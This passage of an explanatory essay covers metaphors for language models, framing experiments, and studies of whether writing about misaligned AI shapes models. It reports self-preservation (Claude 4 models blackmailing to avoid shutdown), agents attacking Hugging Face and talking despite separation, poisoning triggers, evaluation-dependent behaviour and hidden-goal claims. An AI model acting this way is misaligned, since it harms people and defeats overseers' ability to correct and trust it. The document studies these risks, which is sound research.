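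On the role-play and operating system views, the story changed which character was speaking or how the Assistant understood the situation. We would then expect the assistant to remain unusually willing to discuss locks until something reverses the change. Developers could try to stabilise the character, as Lu and colleagues did with activation capping. On Dearnaley's puppeteer view, the problem began earlier, with the people who wrote and rated the training examples and perhaps never thought about fiction. If the problem is a void, the Assistant never had a view about locks, and someone should write one for it, with reasons.

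Someone who thinks of a model as a bureaucracy would want published rules and a way to appeal, because an applicant who fails under one heading at a government office may succeed under another. The advice that follows from the ghost metaphor is the least specific, which is to expect uneven behaviour and test widely. If the system is a flock, two requests that got different answers may have gone to different models, so an investigator should trace which model handled each.

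Someone who accepts the shoggoth metaphor would treat the refusal as an act and the explanation as the model's real behavior, or would suspect that a hidden agent had some use for the answer. Either way, no number of polite refusals would reassure them. They would want to look inside the network or not deploy it.

Nearly all the metaphors fit this one incident, so it hardly helps us choose between them. A larger set of wordings would help more. If the successful ones mostly share vocabulary or formatting, the parrot and the JPEG explain them best. If they use different words but imply a similar speaker or situation, role-play explains them better. If they have neither in common but the answers all help bring about the same outcome, a hidden agent becomes more plausible.

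Related experiments show the first two patterns. Dubiński and colleagues made one model hostile again by asking it to format its answers as Python strings, and another by mentioning a fishing trip. The first trigger is a format and the second is a situation, so describing even one line of research takes more than one of these metaphors.

### Should people switch between metaphors?

Shanahan and colleagues recommend being ready "to shift freely between multiple metaphors" rather than clinging to one. Gupta, Atef and colleagues (2024), in *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?*, make a similar case with an example from science teaching. Students find it easier to picture an electric current as flowing water, but may then wonder how the water gets into the wires. The image also doesn't explain how a current releases energy, and picturing small balls rubbing together may work better for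 that.

They also describe what can happen when someone has only one picture of a language model. In May 2023 a teacher at Texas A&M University pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT generated replies claiming authorship, as it also does for famous passages from *Crime and Punishment*, and several students were denied graduation. The teacher seems to have imagined an entity that remembers its past work. Anyone who knew about the twenty-questions game would have been suspicious, because a model can generate a claim to have written an essay in the same way that it generates a claim to have been thinking of a cat.

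The objection to switching metaphors is that someone who can always switch can explain anything. Suppose the user now drops the story and asks directly how to pick a different lock. Someone who favours the role-play metaphor might put the chance that the model answers at 90%, because the more permissive character should persist. Someone who favours the bureaucracy metaphor might put it at 20%, because a plain request falls under the old heading again.

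A person who waits for the result can claim the first prediction if the assistant answers and the second if it refuses. That amounts to giving one outcome a 90% chance and the other 80%, though the two can't total more than 100%. The explanation will sound good either way, but it can't help anyone who needs to know the result beforehand.

The problem disappears if the person commits in advance to how likely an answer is under each metaphor. If they are equally confident in the two metaphors, the chance of an answer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55%. If the assistant does answer, their confidence in role-play should rise from 50% to 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Holding several metaphors is then no different from holding several hypotheses, since evidence can count against some of them.

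Shanahan and colleagues' switch between metaphors meets this standard better than their word "freely" suggests. They start with a chatbot that plays one character, then move to many possible characters because the first picture can't explain what happens when a user regenerates an answer. Physics teachers can likewise say where the water comparison fails, because they have equations for electric current that don't depend on it. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, but some measurements can already replace a metaphor. In the lock example, researchers with access to the model's activations could measure whether the story moved the model away from the Assistant and whether the model moved back when the story ended.

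## Does the image change how people judge AI risk?

The choice of metaphor for a language model matters only if metaphors affect people's judgement. Psychologists have tested this mostly with metaphors for crime. Their results suggest that a single word can change what people want done about a problem, though usually not by much.

### A beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others mostly proposed social reform, such as better schools. People asked about real beasts and viruses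 similarly say that a city should hunt down a beast but find the source of a virus and stop it spreading.

In a second experiment, the two versions differed by only one word, and the gap was similar, at 71% to 54%. The gap disappeared when people just gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a text without the metaphor, so the word had to describe crime to have an effect. The metaphor affected which facts people chose to look up when it came in the first sentence, but not when it came in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read after it. If so, the shoggoth should influence someone who sees it before ever using a chatbot more than someone who has used one for years.

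The metaphor influenced students' answers in the first experiment, but only 3% of them identified it as important. Most pointed to the crime figures.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments and found no effect of calling crime a "beast" or a "virus" in any of them. They added a version that called crime a "problem", and in two experiments they also asked people's views beforehand. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the text used. The first three experiments had too few participants to detect a small effect reliably. The fourth had 1,026, but only 350 of them read the original text with "beast" or "virus".

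The disagreement depended partly on how to classify one of the answers people could choose, setting up neighbourhood watch programmes. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, found that people had come to see this as reform rather than enforcement. When they reclassified it, support for enforcement in the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues was about five percentage points higher in the beast group than in the virus group.

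Reclassifying answers after seeing the results makes it easier to find the effect one hoped for. A more convincing test dropped the ambiguous answer and asked 521 people to choose between police patrols and education reform. Of those who read "beast", 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read "virus". Political party made a bigger difference, with 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats choosing patrols. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that the metaphor could matter more than party.

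### How large is the effect in general?

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also find small effects. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) reports an average correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and changing people's attitudes. If opinion were evenly split overall, this would mean about 53.5% of people agreed after reading the metaphor and 46.5% after reading the literal version. The correlation rose to 0.42, or roughly 71% against 29%, when a message on a familiar subject used a single new metaphor early on.

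In a pooled analysis of 91 later experiments on political messages, with almost 35,000 participants, metaphors had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put the average person who read the metaphor at the 54th percentile of those who did not. Metaphors had a larger effect on beliefs, at 0.29, but no clear effect on what people intended to do.

In early 2023 the shoggoth was new, and people often used it to begin an explanation, but most of the public knew little about language models. The models are now familiar, but the image is no longer new, so it has never met all the conditions for the largest effect at once. These figures are only a rough guide because the 91 experiments used text and the shoggoth is usually a picture.

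In a review of research on framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describe one way a description can influence people, which is by shaping how they fill in missing details. If Isabel sends back a burger in a restaurant and leaves in a hurry, we may suspect that she didn't pay, but if she does the same at a friend's barbecue, we are more likely to think she was embarrassed. Similarly, someone who pictures a chatbot as a shoggoth might interpret a pause as concealment, while someone who pictures it as a search engine might attribute the pause to a slow connection.

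Descriptions can also arouse emotion or affect what people think of the speaker. A reader who sees the shoggoth as a symbol of a group they distrust might take AI risk less seriously after seeing it, so we can't assume that a frightening picture makes everyone more worried.

### What the public compares AI to

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted most of them into 20 groups. Tools and brains each made up 10%, and search engines 9%. Monsters weren't common enough to form a group. The nearest groups were animals (2%), which included a tame wolf that might be dangerous, and folklore characters (1%), which included both devils and fairy godmothers.

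Over the same period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as humanlike rose by 34%, and the average warmth of the metaphors rose by 41%. Cheng and colleagues measured human-likeness with a language model that estimated which pronoun would best fit the sentence:

score = log((P(he) + P(she)) / P(it))

A score above zero counts as humanlike. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is more likely than "it is a teacher". A shoggoth would probably score below zero because people call monsters "it". But viewers of the drawing still judge the creature as a kind of person.

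People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, and those who compared it to a god or a brain trusted it more. Age, sex, race, date and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphor groups explained another 3%, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness explained 6% more.

Cheng and colleagues point out that their data can't show what caused what. Calling AI a thief might reduce someone's trust, but someone who already distrusts AI is also more likely to call it a thief. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports a large US survey in which people's trust in AI and the risks they perceived from it predicted whether they supported slowing it down or banning some kinds of it. An image that reduced trust might therefore increase support for regulation, but these surveys show only correlations between the image and trust, and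 between trust and support.

No experiment seems to have tested whether seeing the shoggoth changes how people judge AI risk. Researchers could test this by giving several groups the same facts about a model, paired with the shoggoth for one group, an actor for another and a plain diagram for a third. They would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.11 standard deviations between two groups.

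To test whether the shoggoth image improves people's judgment of AI risk, researchers could describe two polite models to them, one that had passed a thorough inspection and one that nobody had inspected. If the image made people equally more suspicious of both, it would have frightened them without helping them tell the two apart. Measuring only fear wouldn't be enough, because more fear is an improvement only if people weren't worried enough to begin with.

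### Is the image propaganda?

People were criticising names that imply unsupported conclusions long before language models existed. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then credited it with understanding. He suggested giving it a name like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood. In 2024 the alignment researcher Alex Turner made the same complaint about writing on AI risk. He has argued, for example, that the word "reward" leads people to expect a trained model to want reward, when reward is a number that determines how training changes the model.

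McDermott's test can be applied to the shoggoth too. If we call the trained network G0034 and say that it usually replies politely, nothing in that description suggests that G0034 has a secret aim, so anyone who thinks it does would have to give evidence.

Some critics go further and call the image propaganda. A LessWrong commenter who had read one argument about this noticed that the image sometimes meant that models were psychopathic and sometimes only that they thought differently from people. The commenter thought it obvious that nobody understands everything going on in a model, but doubted that models have true goals that are horrific and alien. Such claims are easier to judge separately and without a frightening picture.

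Someone can post the monster image to suggest that a chatbot has horrifying aims, then defend only the weaker claim that nobody fully understands it. This shift in meaning protects the stronger claim from criticism, and the audience will probably remember the monster even if the defence succeeds.

The best defense of the image is that many people trust a polite chatbot too readily, and the drawing corrects this in a few seconds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of models would do something dangerous if they had the chance. Of these, 85% reply politely in a test conversation, compared with 90% of the safe ones. After a polite reply, the chance that a model is dangerous falls only from 20% to about 19%. Anyone greatly reassured by the reply would be mistaken, and the small mask on the large body is a memorable reminder of this.

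A written warning might not work as well as the image. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds, and say this may happen even when people know they are talking to a computer. They also describe a theory that humans evolved to detect agents too readily, because mistaking a bush for a predator is much less dangerous than missing a real one. A defender of the shoggoth could similarly argue that fearing a safe AI is much less dangerous than missing a dangerous one.

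This is a good argument for precautions, but not for believing there is a predator. A walker can step back from a rustling bush while thinking the noise is probably the wind. The calculation about politeness has a similar limit. Polite replies are weak evidence that a model is safe, and they would be evidence of danger only if dangerous models were polite more often than safe ones. Someone who would become more suspicious after either a polite or a rude reply should already have been more suspicious before reading it.

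"Propaganda" seems too strong a word for the original drawing, given how little the artist claimed for it in the *Times*. The word is fairer when people use the monster in place of evidence. Even if everyone knows the picture is a joke, that doesn't excuse this use. In the crime experiments, people who remembered the metaphor were no more influenced by it than people who had forgotten it, which suggests that its influence doesn't depend on consciously reasoning with it.

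### Mistakes in both directions

Someone who takes the shoggoth literally may see a hidden will behind every failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a police website while following instructions to fill in forms, but they would look for a motive. They would put too much effort into searching for secret goals and too little into routine safeguards, such as checking a test's instructions, giving agents tasks that are possible and making sure the internet connection is off.

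People who accept the image may also dismiss character training as cosmetic, as a *Wall Street Journal* article did when it compared post-training to makeup. That view undervalues methods that have changed models' behaviour in experiments, including inoculation prompting and retraining on good examples. People who hold it might rely entirely on containment, which does not improve the advice a model gives its intended users.

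Looking for a hidden agent behind the Assistant can also distract people from the Assistant itself. If long training loosened the Assistant's idea of honesty, people searching for a second agent would find nothing and be falsely reassured. Testing the Assistant's own values in many settings, and repeating the tests after each stage of training, is an undervalued safeguard. For example, testers who never mentioned fishing would have missed some of the hostility of the model trained on poisoned fish recipes.

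People who reject the image completely are more likely to trust a model because it is polite, and they may give too much weight to pleasant test conversations and to what it writes about its own values. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that the attack was unethical, and most of those active at the time still joined in. Limits on what an agent can access and records of what it did are more useful than its stated principles.

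Nobody has found a hidden agent, but training could still create one as post-training grows. Someone who ruled this out would see little reason to inspect a model's internal activity after each major round of reinforcement learning, or to keep earlier versions for comparison.

The best way to divide effort among these safeguards depends on how bad each kind of failure would be, as well as how likely it is. Suppose that out of 100 future incidents, a bad test set-up would cause 60, a bad persona 30 and a hidden agent 10. Also suppose that a safety team has five months, and that each month spent on one cause halves the harm remaining from it. The table shows how much harm would remain, counting an ordinary incident as one unit.

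| How the team spends five months | Harm left if hidden-agent incidents are no worse than others | Harm left if they are ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| All five on hidden agents | 90.3 | 93.1 |
| Three on test set-ups, two on personas | 25 | 115 |
| Two on hidden agents, two on test set-ups, one on personas | 32.5 | 55 |

With these numbers, ignoring hidden agents is the best of the three plans if the incidents they cause are no worse than others, and the worst if those incidents are ten times as harmful. Spending everything on hidden agents is a poor plan in both cases. Two people who agree that a hidden agent is unlikely could therefore still disagree about how hard to look for one. Real safeguards also overlap more than the example allows. Cutting a test off from the internet limits the harm whether the cause is a confused model, a cruel persona or a hidden agent.

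### The argument over "AI civilizations"

A dispute in August 2026 showed that similar problems can arise without mention of a monster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published what he called a plain English account of the Hugging Face attack, and soon made a video of it, *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026). He wrote that "3 consecutive secret AI civilizations got started, then got wiped out", and that the third took over part of OpenAI. Wright (2026), in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate Over AI*, reports that Patel named two important agents Philip and Alexander, like the kings of Macedon.

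Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called the account "dangerously misleading". He agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that this showed a need for much better testing and isolation, but he objected to the language. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, agreed with Seth. He quoted Douglas Hofstadter, who had compared another writer's work to good food blended with dog excrement so that nobody could tell which was which.

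The word "civilization" usefully conveys that the agents worked together, which someone who pictured a single monster would be slow to expect. But it also suggests a people with a common identity and a wish to survive, and "wiped out" makes the end of a group of running programs sound like a massacre. Readers who accept those suggestions may worry about revenge, when the more urgent problem is that agents OpenAI meant to keep apart could communicate.

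Wright contrasts Patel's story with one about bots "operating mindlessly according to the dictates of their code". The second story would also mislead an investigator into looking for a faulty line of code. There isn't one, because nobody wrote code telling the agents to attack Hugging Face. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence, without assuming humanlike intentions. The term fits agents that were trying to get a passing score better than agents that risked their own scores to help others, since nobody had specified helping others as a goal.

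In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan warns that it is much easier to start taking words like "thinks" literally with language models than with phones. People say that a phone "thinks" they are in the car park, and this is harmless because nobody tries to reason with the phone. For language models, he recommends repeatedly stepping back to recall how the systems work.

Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, lists "self-sacrifice" among the disputed words. An investigator can check the records to see whether an agent put its own task at risk for others, but not whether it felt anything noble. Someone who reads "self-sacrifice" will expect agents to take such risks for one another again, which a drier description might not suggest. Researchers can test this prediction without deciding what the agents feel, by forbidding them to help one another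 and seeing whether they still do.

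## Does writing about monstrous AI affect the models trained on it?

Companies train language models on web pages that include shoggoth jokes, film plots and research papers about deceptive AI. If a network learns from this text what an AI is like, and then learns that the Assistant is an AI, it might give the Assistant some of a monster's traits. The alignment researcher Alex Turner described this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). The worry is that training a model on predictions of misaligned AI, which acts on aims its developers did not intend, helps to make the model misaligned.

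### How a description can become behaviour

A model can learn to do something from a description alone. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and others trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, the training text also described Pangolin as made by a company called Latent, and the model answered in German when the prompt identified it only as Latent's AI.

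In a 2025 experiment, Hua and others trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents that described it as adding type hints (notes about what kind of data the code handles) to Python code only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added them when it could infer that it was being evaluated. Type hints are harmless, but people fear a hidden agent partly because it might behave differently in tests, and in this experiment a description was enough to produce that pattern.

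Stories about AI could work in the same way. Under the persona selection model, a story about a cruel computer gives the network evidence about the Assistant's character, because both are AIs. A story about a cruel pirate would be much weaker evidence. Post-training may or may not outweigh the evidence from stories about AI.

### Where the paperclips came from

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and gave it a phrase about its secret goal to complete. The model completed the phrase with "making paperclips", reasoned that nobody could detect this goal unless it raised the subject, and then gave an ordinary, helpful reply. It may have been drawing on stories about monstrous AI when it named that goal.

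Marks and colleagues' argument that the goal came from stories instead of post-training depends on how odd the goal is. If the model's stated goal had been to get high test scores, post-training would have been a more plausible source.

The shoggoth meme also makes it harder to learn what lies beneath a model's mask by asking the model. A model trained on the meme could answer "a shoggoth" whether or not it contained a hidden agent. If stories did make a model act like a monster, they would most likely do so by changing the Assistant or supplying another character, so the danger would be real but a hidden agent would not be its cause.

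### The main experiment

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test by training models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

The baseline model trained on ordinary text. For a second model, a filter removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of intelligent non-human beings such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. Two other models trained on the ordinary text plus news articles, research papers, film plots and other documents that language models had written for the experiment. These documents made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AIs choosing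 harmful actions, and the other's described AIs choosing good ones.

Tice and colleagues measured misalignment with 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote this question from a passage in *AI 2027*. The researchers told the models that they were AIs, asked each question in eight formats, including both orders of the options, and counted the misaligned choices. They had written documents to match 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503, which were based on a textbook, tested whether any effect spread to questions without matching documents.

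Before post-training, the baseline model chose the misaligned action in 45% of the first group of questions and 40% of the textbook questions. The rates were 31% and 22% for the filtered model, 51% and 40% for the model with harmful examples, and 9% and 6% for the model with good examples. The good examples therefore had an effect beyond the situations they described, but the harmful ones did not.

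All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on about two million conversations and training on pairs of better and worse replies. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in midtraining, or only in a short final stage that made up about 1% of the training before post-training. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the first group of questions.

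| Text about AI | Before post-training | After, told it is an AI assistant | After, told it is a helpful, honest and harmless one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Harmful examples added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Harmful examples added in midtraining | 67% | 47% | 42% |
| Harmful examples added at the end | 74% | 48% | 43% |
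| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Good examples added in midtraining | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| Good examples added at the end | 1% | 14% | 9% |

The harmful examples left a lasting increase in misalignment of six to nine percentage points when they appeared late in training, but when they appeared throughout, the finished model was less misaligned than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that learns early what it looks like, but they have no clear explanation.

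This makes it hard to say what ordinary writing about AI does. After post-training, the model trained on less of it and the model trained on extra harmful examples both did better than the baseline, so more dark text doesn't simply make a model worse. The baseline may have done worse partly because it favored answers by their position more than the other models did. Each question appears in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Tice and colleagues chose question formats that limited this problem, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. They also had the resources to train each version only once, so some of the differences may be chance.

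The test has other limits. Choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out a deception, which models this small could not do. The post-training included neither reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers nor safety examples aimed at risks such as power-seeking. The added documents also described the same situations as the main questions. The effect was much weaker when Tice and colleagues instead used fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Jokes about AI having tentacles are even less related to the test questions than that novel is.

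### What happens in larger models?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a similar experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. One version trained on 230,000 of the harmful documents from Tice and colleagues, another on 230,000 of the good ones and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training but no safety training. On the original questions, they ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller.

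In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, OpenAI found no consistent difference between the effects of the good and harmful documents. In the conversations, models trained on either set did at least as well as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that any reading about alignment failures might help a model recognise them and so learn to avoid them. That would also fit the odd result for harmful examples added throughout training. But OpenAI notes that its 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few to have much effect.

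Stories play a larger role in Anthropic's results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed people in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which they used no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that models acting as agents therefore fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect from an AI, and treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story.

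Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network assigns a 60% chance to an AI committing blackmail in a thriller and a 1% chance in an ordinary office record. If it gives a text a 10% chance of being a thriller, the chance of blackmail is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 7%. If the imminent shutdown and the email about an executive's affair raise the chance of a thriller to 80%, the chance of blackmail rises to about 48%, even though the network's probabilities for each kind of text haven't changed.

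In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was relying on expectations about AIs in general. Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on these stories reduced blackmail, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In one experiment, training on a large set of these stories and documents about Claude's intended character cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

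Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes a TechCrunch report of the company's statement that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". This is a stronger claim than the one in the technical account, which says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Training on stories about well-behaved AI can reduce blackmail even if stories about evil AI did not cause it. Training on examples of Claude advising users about ethical dilemmas, with no stories, also reduced a model's rate of misbehavior in such scenarios from 22% to about 1%.

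Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the documents about Claude's character lasted through reinforcement learning, but in OpenAI's experiment most of the effect faded. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI had deliberately left out safety training. Good descriptions of AI may therefore work mainly by giving later safety training a better starting point.

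The clearest case of a commercial model copying a misbehaving AI involves research papers. Transformer quotes Anthropic's report that a Claude 4 model in training sometimes took on "the persona of the deceptive AI" from published transcripts of an earlier Anthropic experiment. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

### Expectations that spread through conversation

The 2026 study that offered models six possible selves also found that a model's account of its own nature can shift with the assumptions of the person talking to it, even if the conversation is about something else. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, so this isn't an effect of training. But people publish conversations with chatbots, and later models train on them. Someone who expects a monster may get replies that fit and post them online, where they add to the training data about what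 AIs are like.

The two routes are easy to confuse. If Anyone Builds It's *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers* mentions that xAI's Grok 3 called itself MechaHitler, and that Grok 4 identified itself as MechaHitler too, based on posts it had read about this. If Grok 4 found those posts by searching the web, its training may have played no part.

*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) collects fairy tales from 12 models under three sets of instructions. The first is empty, the second is the original text that set up Bing's notorious chatbot, Sydney, in 2023, and the third says only "You are Sydney". Under the third, any information about Sydney beyond the name has to come from training, so the design separates the influence of training from that of detailed instructions.

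No study seems to have isolated the effect of writing about the shoggoth in this way. The filter that Tice and colleagues used probably removed much of that writing, but also most other writing about AI. Writing about the shoggoth is probably a tiny share of training data. If the web held ten million tokens of it, they would make up less than 0.0001% of a 15-trillion-token training set, a share about 15,000 times smaller than that of the added documents in the main experiment.

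Researchers could test the effect of more text about monstrous AI by training three copies of one base model, one on explanations of the masked shoggoth, one on explanations of the operating system view and one on unrelated text. After identical post-training, they could compare both how the models describe themselves and how they behave as agents, since a model might learn to call itself a mask without behaving any worse.

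### Should people write less about dangerous AI?

Turner's post does not recommend that people stop describing how AI could go wrong, although some have suggested this in response to the worry. After Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked for a disclaimer, Turner added a note that the place to intervene is in AI training, not in human conversation.

Another commenter pointed out that silence would make sense only if warnings about AI could make a model dangerous and other human text could not. Even then it would be too late, because stories about dangerous AI, such as *2001*, already exist. If no human text can make a model dangerous, writing about the danger does no harm of this kind. If ordinary text can, people need to know, and they can't find out unless somebody discusses it.

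AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies to readers who feared that *AI 2027* would help bring about its own predictions. It accepts that this can happen, but argues that it usually happens only when the prophecy is extremely prominent in training and little later training counteracts it. In an earlier study, training on documents about cheating made a model cheat more, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. Tice and colleagues did find lasting increases, an exception to this pattern, though their harmful examples were very prominent and came late.

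Developers could filter out the text instead of asking people not to write it, but this has drawbacks. A model trained without text about AI deception would be less useful to people studying how to prevent it. Before post-training, the filtered model also scored higher than the baseline for traits such as narcissism, perhaps because its training data included so little about how an AI should behave that its answers were closer to guesses. Adding examples of AI behaving well worked better than filtering, and many of those examples described an AI considering the harmful option before rejecting it.

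Narrower filters are easier to justify. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues for training data that leaves out discussions of the security measures researchers use against AI. A model trying to evade those measures would then have to work them out for itself and might make mistakes. Developers could also keep stories about harmful AIs but label them as bad examples.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that none of this would help with a sufficiently capable AI, because it could work out for itself that resources are useful and that it can't finish a task once someone has switched it off. This is the argument from instrumental convergence. If bad behaviour comes mainly from stories, removing or outweighing them should keep working as models improve. If it comes mainly from reasoning about goals, doing so should help less as models get better at planning. Nobody has yet tested this by repeating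 the main experiment with a series of increasingly capable models.
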